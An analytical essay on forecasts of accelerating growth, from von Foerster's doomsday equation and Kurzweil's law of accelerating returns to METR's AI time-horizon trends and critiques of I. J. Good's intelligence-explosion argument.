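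The growth rate departed from the curve much sooner than the total did. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, while the curve's rates for those decades are 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 percent. Growth therefore stopped following the formula in the 1970s, but the population had got so far ahead in the 1960s that it took about twenty years to fall back to the curve. As a result, the total still appeared to fit the equation in 1990.

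The formula fails even with its margin of error. The margin runs to the spring of 2032, so the date has not yet passed, but a curve that reached infinity then would require more than 30 billion people now.

### More people, more inventors

Von Foerster and colleagues borrowed their explanation from game theory. Animals that communicate poorly have to compete with one another, so crowding hurts them. People can talk, so they can form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be a more effective coalition, better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, and so grow faster. Von Foerster's group cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs of this. They proposed the idea tentatively and tested it only by the fit of the curve, which many other mechanisms could also have produced.

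Kremer, an economist, gave a more specific mechanism. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use a new idea once it is invented, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed, like Malthus, that population is always as large as the available technology can support. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the doomsday equation with k = 1.

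Kremer also had a better test. If the mechanism is right, then among regions with no contact with one another, technology should have advanced faster in those that started with more people. Kremer found that it did. Johansen and Sornette list the regions as Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. Four cases are very few, and the regions differed in much besides population, but comparing them gives some evidence about the cause, which a single curve for the whole world cannot give.

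### Why growth left the curve

People began to have fewer children. Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The population took 48 years to go from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to go from 4 to 8 billion. On the doomsday curve, the second doubling would have taken half as long as the first.

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose closing section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. It estimates that this would require the birth rate to fall by about half, with families of just over two children. Birth rates have since fallen by about that much, though the population is still growing. Hart cites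 a forecast that it will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

Kremer's model helps explain why the change came when it did. In the simple version, every improvement in technology immediately leads to more people, so nobody gets richer. If population needs time to catch up, incomes rise in the meantime. Once incomes are high, people tend to have fewer children as they get richer, so population growth slows. The feedback that produced the acceleration therefore eventually weakens it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a similar combination of growth theory and falling birth rates to explain why the growth of world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

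### How seriously the authors meant it

Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Cohen told Gibbs that the day was a joke, and that an error of 5.5 years was too large to support a date that precise. The fitted value of 2026.87 does correspond to roughly 12 to 16 November, which includes the birthday.

The paper contains other jokes. It runs the curve backwards to date a hypothetical Adam, when N = 1, to about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the paper's figure for the age of the universe. It also discusses sending people into space to relieve the crowding, with regret that nobody could give the travellers a permit to come back.

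*Science*, which had published the paper, ran a retrospective by Javier Birchenall as the date approached. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the model's innovation, early successes and final failure, but thinks he missed the irony. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to project a complex system forward as if its rules could not change, and to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

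The second half of this is plainly in the paper, but the first half is harder to find. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and that they had "considerable confidence" it would do so for at least three more. This may be irony too, but they seem to have believed in the mechanism even though they were joking about the date. MacEachern likewise told Gibbs that von Foerster's group did not expect humanity to end, and that the theatrical date kept people reading an article whose mathematics would otherwise have lost most of them.

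### Infinity in the output of the world economy

Kremer tested a similar curve on population alone, with data going back a million years. Johansen and Sornette tested population, world output and several stock-market indices, and found that all of them grew faster than exponentially. When they fitted a simple curve to population data up to 1998, it reached infinity in about 2078. Forty more years of data and a slightly more flexible formula had moved the date half a century from the 1960 estimate. They then added oscillations around the curve, which improved the fit but also gave the curve more freedom, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy.

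Neither of them expected an infinite number of people. They wrote that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster as it settles. In the ideal mathematics the speed becomes infinite at a finite moment, but in reality friction stops the coin just before that. They read the fall in population growth after 1970 similarly, as a sign that the transition had already begun.

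This goes further than the mathematics allows. No real quantity can reach infinity, so the mathematics shows only that the formula must fail by the predicted date. Population growth departed from the doomsday curve gradually, about fifty years before that date, as families got smaller. Johansen and Sornette would answer that a change over a few decades is abrupt on a scale of two thousand years. But if both an explosion and a slowdown count as the predicted transition, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the prediction.

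Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, was more cautious. He estimated the value of everything the world produced in a year, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, and fitted an equation that let random shocks speed growth up or slow it down. He had hoped the randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the fitted equation made it all but certain, with a median date of 2047 and a margin of 16 years either way. However, growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the equation would have predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier.

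Roodman takes the infinities to mean that a model is inaccurate outside a certain range, because factors it leaves out start to matter there. One such factor is the time it takes people to adopt inventions. His equations assume that new ideas spread instantly, and adding a delay would be enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. He thinks that if the long acceleration resumes, AI is the most likely cause. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion describes a similar feedback loop, with machines in place of people.

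But Roodman also added natural resources to a simpler model of the economy and had growth use them up. Output again grew slowly for centuries and then shot up, but this time the resources ran down and output collapsed with them.

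## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that technology can keep growing because tools are a resource for making better tools, and when one method reaches its limit, people move on to another. He contrasts this with rabbits in Australia, which multiply only until they run short of food and space. From this argument he built the best-known version of the accelerating change claim and a method for predicting when future inventions will be made.

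In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil explains that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for them, not because they can't get something to work. So he began tracking trends in computers, data storage, gene scanning and other fields to time his own products. He later extended the same curves decades further than he needed for product planning.

### From better tools to dates

Kurzweil's argument starts from a feedback loop. Engineers use computers to design computers, so a better machine speeds up the design of the next one. He thinks biological evolution works the same way and that technology continues it at a faster pace.

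Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of them. Each new technology took over as improvement in the old one slowed, and he argues that the successive S-curves together form an exponential curve.

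A series of technologies that each level off need not produce exponential growth overall. If each technology levels off at ten times the limit of the one before, performance rises ten-thousandfold after four of them, and from a distance the chain looks exponential. But if each new technology only adds a fixed amount, the limits are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the chain looks like a straight line. Kurzweil's law is therefore a claim about the size and timing of the jumps, and only measurement can support it.

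Kurzweil compared 49 machines from the twentieth century by their calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He found that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his curve of computing power, $1,000 buys that much in about 2023, and one cent does in about 2037. As he points out, a large error in the brain estimate would move these dates by only a few years, because by 2023 his curve rises tenfold about every three years. An error in the growth rate matters much more. By his formula, computing power had to double about 22 times from its 2001 level to reach the brain figure. If each doubling took 18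 months instead of a year, the date would move from 2023 to 2034.

### The equations behind the curve

The essay includes a small mathematical model. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. He next supposes that N, the money people spend on computing, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of W is then proportional to N, which gives his "double" exponential. (The final formula in the essay contains a slip. It multiplies out to an exponent in t², which makes the growth rate rise only in a straight line. The assumptions do lead to a double exponential, and so does the separate formula that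 he fitted to the data.)

The model assumes that V is proportional to W, which Kurzweil calls conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But if every unit of knowledge multiplied V by the same factor, the simpler version of the model, with constant spending, would give V = 1/(T − t) in suitable units. This is the hyperbolic curve of the doomsday equation, which becomes infinite at date T. If instead each piece of knowledge were harder to find than the last, growth could be slower than exponential. So the model shows that growth would be exponential if V were proportional to W, but it doesn't explain why growth should be exponential.

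### What is special about 2045

Kurzweil's two most famous predictions are for 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He predicts that by 2045 we will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with our machines, and he calls this event the Singularity. He expects most of the intelligence in our civilisation to be nonbiological by then, but still regards the result as a human civilisation.

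The figure of a billion comes from a calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly what he thought all human brains perform together. A world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year.

Kurzweil's double exponential doesn't suddenly turn steep at any date, as the doubling times from the formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers show:

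| Year | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 8.3 months |
| 2060 | 6.9 months |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because his curve then crosses a level he judged large enough to count as a transformation. The curve itself does not change that year. In the same book, he considered an earlier level, when the computers built in a single year would match the capacity of all living human brains. He expected this in the early 2030s but rejected it as not profound enough. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the date of 2045 but describes minds expanding by millions of times, rather than the earlier book's billion. At the pace his formula gives for the 2040s, growing from a million to a billion takes about seven years.

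Kurzweil also describes the break as the point at which people can no longer keep up. That would be a real threshold, but where it falls depends on how quickly people can learn and adapt, which a graph of calculations per dollar does not show.

### Hand-picked milestones

Computing is Kurzweil's best-measured example, but he believes that the rate of progress in general doubles about every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His evidence is a list of milestones that come closer together over time. The first cells took billions of years to develop, and the animal body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while recent major changes such as the World Wide Web took only a few years.

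Whoever compiles such a list chooses the events, and people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian in the year 5000 might count printing, the telephone and the Web as a single step, and the same history would then show less acceleration. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and a natural history museum, and showing that they all followed roughly the same line. This answers the suspicion that he chose the events to suit himself, but it does not remove a bias towards recent events that all the compilers shared.

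One of those compilers, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, drew the opposite conclusion. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen sets of milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implies that the rate of change has already peaked and will now decline. The first half of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential, so milestones up to the present can't show which curve is right.

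Kurzweil accepts that particular technologies saturate, but replies that another has always taken over. By his count this has happened at least four times in computing. Four cases are some evidence that it will happen again, but not that the next technology will arrive on schedule. In 2001 he thought the sixth technology would obviously be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Since then, AI hardware has improved mostly through flat silicon chips that do many simple calculations at once, with less precise arithmetic. He was right that engineers would find a way around the limits of ordinary processors, but largely wrong about how they would do it. He also grants that matter and energy set a final limit, but does not expect anybody to approach it this century.

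### Hardware, software and understanding

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *Technology Review* in 2011. Fast hardware is useless without software to run on it, and they saw no sign that software was improving exponentially. They thought people would have to understand how minds work before they could write software as capable as a human mind. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance.

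Kurzweil had already agreed in 2001 that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He planned to get the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design. He argued that this design must be fairly simple, because the human genome contains perhaps 100 million bytes once repetition is removed, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. In his reply to Allen and Greaves, he added that software does improve quickly. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms had made solving one standard planning problem about 43,000 times faster, compared with about 1,000 times from better hardware.

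The genome argument is weak because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and because a genome builds a brain only with the help of cells, a body and years of experience. The point about algorithms is better, though it concerns a problem that mathematicians could already state exactly.

Both sides have since turned out to be partly wrong. Allen and Greaves were right that scientists would be slow to understand the brain. Neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and nothing comparable exists for the human brain's 86 billion. But AI developers didn't need that understanding. They trained large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had to understand first. Kurzweil had mentioned a route like this in 2001,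 when he imagined computers reading all of the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain was more promising. Because training needs so much computation, the growth of hardware mattered more to AI than Allen and Greaves allowed.

### How the dates have fared

Kurzweil's predicted dates for hardware milestones have mostly been too early. In 2001 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene would perform a million billion calculations per second by 2005, but no computer did so until 2008. He expected supercomputers to match his figure for the brain by 2010, and they did so in about 2012.

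The $1,000 brain is further behind schedule. After inflation, $1,000 in 2001 is about $1,800 now. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000, performs at most about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second, a sixth of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. Even that count favors his prediction, because it uses numbers of very low precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the card reaches less than a hundredth of his figure.

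His software predictions have a more mixed record. He wrote that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of this century, and the first language models that could do this reasonably well appeared at the end of that decade. He also predicted complete maps of the human brain's neurons and connections for the 2020s, and robots the size of blood cells to scan brains from inside by 2030, but neither is close to being achieved.

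In 2010 Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the same predictions, and they judged fewer than half true. Volunteers graded the predictions for 2019 more harshly, marking more than half as plainly false. Much of the gap comes from ambiguous wording, since it is often unclear whether a prediction requires a device to exist, be on sale or be in everyday use.

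The 2029 prediction has three years left. It seemed extravagant in 2001 and no longer does, but the cost of a calculation is a poor measure of how close the prediction is to coming true, because that depends on what AI systems can do.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures this more directly. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each system's results and uses it to estimate the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

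In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That 27-fold rise is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

Kinniment and colleagues report a faster doubling time of 3.6 months. The two figures are compatible because a calculation from two points depends heavily on both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, between 32 and 106 minutes. Changing the starting point within that range gives doubling times from 3.5 to 5.1 months.

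Both are much shorter than METR's original estimate of about seven months. These are the doubling times, in days, that METR published in January 2026:

| Set of tasks | Models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| Revised, 228 tasks | 196 | 131 | 89 |

Growth has been faster in more recent periods on both sets of tasks. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already seen the same pattern in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, with doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days from March 2025, it would now be under nine hours. The speed-up on these tasks is what the core claim of accelerating change would lead one to expect.

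It is much less clear that growth is still speeding up. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January for models since 2024. Different tasks may explain the difference, since a new set of tasks alone cut one estimate in the table from 165 days to 131. But the figures fit a single change to a faster steady pace at least as well as they fit a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The curve could reach infinity only if the doubling time kept shrinking rapidly. When METR compared curves on its data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

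The speed-up also does not look like a result of Kurzweil's law. His formula shortens the doubling time of computing by less than three months between 2026 and 2045, while the doubling time of METR's horizons fell by more than that within a few years. Such a sudden gain looks more like the steep part of a new S-curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers had focused on these fields, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train a model by rewarding its successes. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

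### How far to trust the horizon

Part of the difficulty is that time horizons are measured in task length, which does not track difficulty evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some leading models of 2024 still had horizons of a few minutes, so a trend that begins there includes some of these easier doublings. The rise since March 2025 lies above that range, where difficulty increased fairly steadily with length, but few of METR's tasks are long enough to test the longest of these horizons.

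The human times for long tasks are also mostly guesses. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 percent, because if every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had hired better programmers for the harder tasks, and that possibility remains untested.

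A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how easily the newest data points can mislead. In January 2026 she predicted that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin from 5 to 66. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast.

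Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam compares horizons at 80 percent success with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave almost 27 hours for the best models on 1 September, while the companies' figures imply roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The 27 hours are a projection from another index and match METR's measurement at 50 percent only by coincidence. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to be explained by method alone. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and have clear criteria for success. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is the more serious objection because it concerns the trend as well as the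 level.

These measurements don't identify the cause of the speed-up. Part of it may come from AI systems helping with AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative on this question from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Davidson (2026) also points out in *Updates from METR report* that AI can improve faster and fully automate research sooner even if the process can't sustain itself afterwards.

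### Growth in computing power

Hardware has been growing more slowly than the horizons. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling about every four and a half months.

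Epoch's figure combines cheaper computation, which Kurzweil called V, with companies' much larger spending on chips, which he called N, so it doesn't test his measure. Spending can't outgrow the economy for long, so N can add only so much growth even if V keeps rising. Growth isn't slowing on every hardware measure. In November Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting every chip sold so far, had grown by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit the work better. It expects that growth to slow too.

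Time horizons thus began to grow faster in the same years that growth in chip sales slowed, so a faster rise in the supply of chips can't explain the change. Developers may have put more of their computing power into the kinds of training that help with METR's tasks, found better methods, or both.

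## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In Kurzweil's feedback loop, engineers use better computers to design the next ones. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, considered what would happen if computers could also do the engineers' part. He made the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vinge quoted that paragraph in 1993, and most discussions of an intelligence explosion still start from it.

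Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

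Most quotations end there, but an article on Gizmodo points out that Good's sentence goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people can stay in control of it. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how the later ones, designed by machines, might work.

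### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so it can design one that is better still, and so on.
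5. Machine intelligence therefore explodes, rising quickly to far above the human level.

Steps 1 to 4 imply that each machine is better than its maker. Step 5 doesn't follow from them, because they don't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to design.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, gives an example. Suppose that a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine outdoes its maker, as Good said it would, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) has a similar series, in which each gain is half the size of the last and a machine that improves itself forever never does more than double its intelligence. (This holds if the first gain is at most 50 percent.)

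The time each step takes is just as uncertain. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

### How Chalmers repaired it

Chalmers rebuilt the argument on three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+, will follow soon afterwards. The third is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, and he makes an exception for cases in which a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents this. He thought a decision to stop, by people or by the machines themselves, was the most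 likely obstacle.

Good's reasoning has to support the last premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, and every AI can make a successor that is at least 10 percent more intelligent still. The gains then compound, and 49 generations are enough to multiply intelligence by 100.

This argument is valid only because of the assumption that the percentage never falls, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The repair therefore depends on a thesis that needs evidence of its own. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

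As evidence, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in their ability to design things determined whether they could produce a computer or nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It can't show that gains will stay proportionate through dozens of rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers, so the example is about design skill, which may not rise in step with intelligence. Turing's machines also couldn't design other machines, so the example doesn't include even one round of machines improving on their own design.

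Chalmers's induction also contains no dates. To get a rapid rise, he adds a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He treats speed and intelligence separately because either could explode without the other. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of speed alone in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' work, and the designers are programs that run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and all the doublings happen within four years. The programs run faster but don't become more intelligent. Good's argument needs only a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes from intelligence becoming infinite in a finite time.

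### The comparison with a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Yudkowsky (2013) uses *k* to explain the issue in Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, with improvements to an AI in place of neutrons.

If each improvement leads to k more, the total number of improvements, including the first, is 1 + k + k² + k³ + .... When k is less than 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − k), so k = 0.5 gives 2 improvements, k = 0.9 gives 10 and k = 0.99 gives 100. When k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

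Yudkowsky's example is the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out far enough to bring k to 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes, until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth at the same k can therefore be 1,200 times as fast if each round takes less time.

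Counting improvements also leaves out their value. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more, but each new one is only half as valuable as the one that led to it, the number of improvements grows without limit while their total value approaches only about 2.2 times that of the first.

Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. Uranium isn't intelligent, and a pile of bricks won't try to push the control rod back out. Fermi had also calculated beforehand which layer of bricks would make the reaction sustain itself, and nobody understands minds well enough to do that for AI. Yudkowsky expects large returns because an AI could use its discoveries to improve the system that makes them. People have invented agriculture, science and computers, but they have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better ways for neurons to work. This is a good reason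 to doubt that past rates of progress limit an AI's progress, but it doesn't establish how large the returns would be.

### A simple model of returns

A small model deals with both size and timing. Let R be the total research done so far and S the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Now assume that

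S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, r is 1 if doubling research doubles quality, and 2 if it quadruples quality.

If AI systems do all the research, and nobody adds more chips, research proceeds at a rate proportional to S:

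dR/dt = cS

where c is a constant. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | First ten doublings |
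|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 1,023 years |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| r = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 3.3 years |

When r = 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and growth is exponential. When r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and total research follows the same kind of curve as population in the doomsday equation. When r = 0.5, better software still speeds up research, but each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

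Growth therefore speeds up only if r is greater than 1, as Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also explains. But values just above and just below 1 differ only modestly at first. With r = 1.1, software becomes a thousand times better in about 7.7 years and infinitely good in about 16. With r = 0.9, it never becomes infinitely good, but it still becomes a thousand times better in 14.5 years, about twice as long. The available estimates of r are too rough to distinguish reliably between values this close.

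### What would stop the curve

Software cannot improve without limit. Many tasks need a minimum number of steps, however clever the programmer is, so even the best possible program can only do them so fast on a fixed set of chips.

Better chips would raise that limit, but chips can improve only so much. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that forcing more energy through a circuit makes it overheat. Even if another technology replaces today's chips, signals can't travel faster than light, and a finite supply of energy can power only a finite amount of computing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, notes that our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expanding beyond it would be slow.

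These limits rule out the infinity in the formula, but they are a poor objection to the core claim. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that the human brain is near the physical limits, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of them. But Ord warns that an intelligence explosion need not reach those limits. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best possible mind, and training data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills. The growth could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

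### Easy improvements run out

Robin Hanson made this objection in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He wrote that some people imagine an intelligence explosion in which an engineer makes itself 1 percent smarter, then does it again slightly faster. If the first round takes a month and the task never gets harder, infinitely many rounds fit into 101 months. Hanson thought the task would get harder, because engineers make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and further years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made engineers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up, because designing chips became harder too.

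Thorstad gives more recent evidence from drug research. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and argues that better anglers can't change this because it is a fact about the pond. AI research has already made some gains that can't be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data.

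The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Even when r = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last, but growth still accelerates because the software improves faster than the problem gets harder. An argument against an explosion therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find so quickly that r falls below 1.

One of Thorstad's own examples shows the difference. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and companies kept Moore's law going by putting in about eighteen times as much research effort. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r in the model was about 5. Growth did not run away, because people still did most of the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip didn't double the number of researchers.

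This doesn't show that r is high for AI software. It also doesn't answer Thorstad's better point, that high returns at one time don't guarantee high returns later. The model keeps r constant, but the features on chips are now so close to the size of atoms that nobody should expect another 21 doublings by the same methods. An intelligence explosion needs r to stay above 1 for long enough, and we can't establish that from early data.

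### Bottlenecks

If AI could do nine tenths of the work in a research project instantly but couldn't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole project would go only ten times faster. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue that one step that is hard to speed up is enough to slow the self-improvement loop, and that some steps, such as building factories and generating electricity, are very unlikely to become thousands of times faster overnight.

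In AI research, experiments may be the hardest step to speed up. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million extra AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. That depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In its basic model, researchers' work could substitute for computing power fairly easily. In a version based on experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, it couldn't, and the self-improvement loop would fizzle out.

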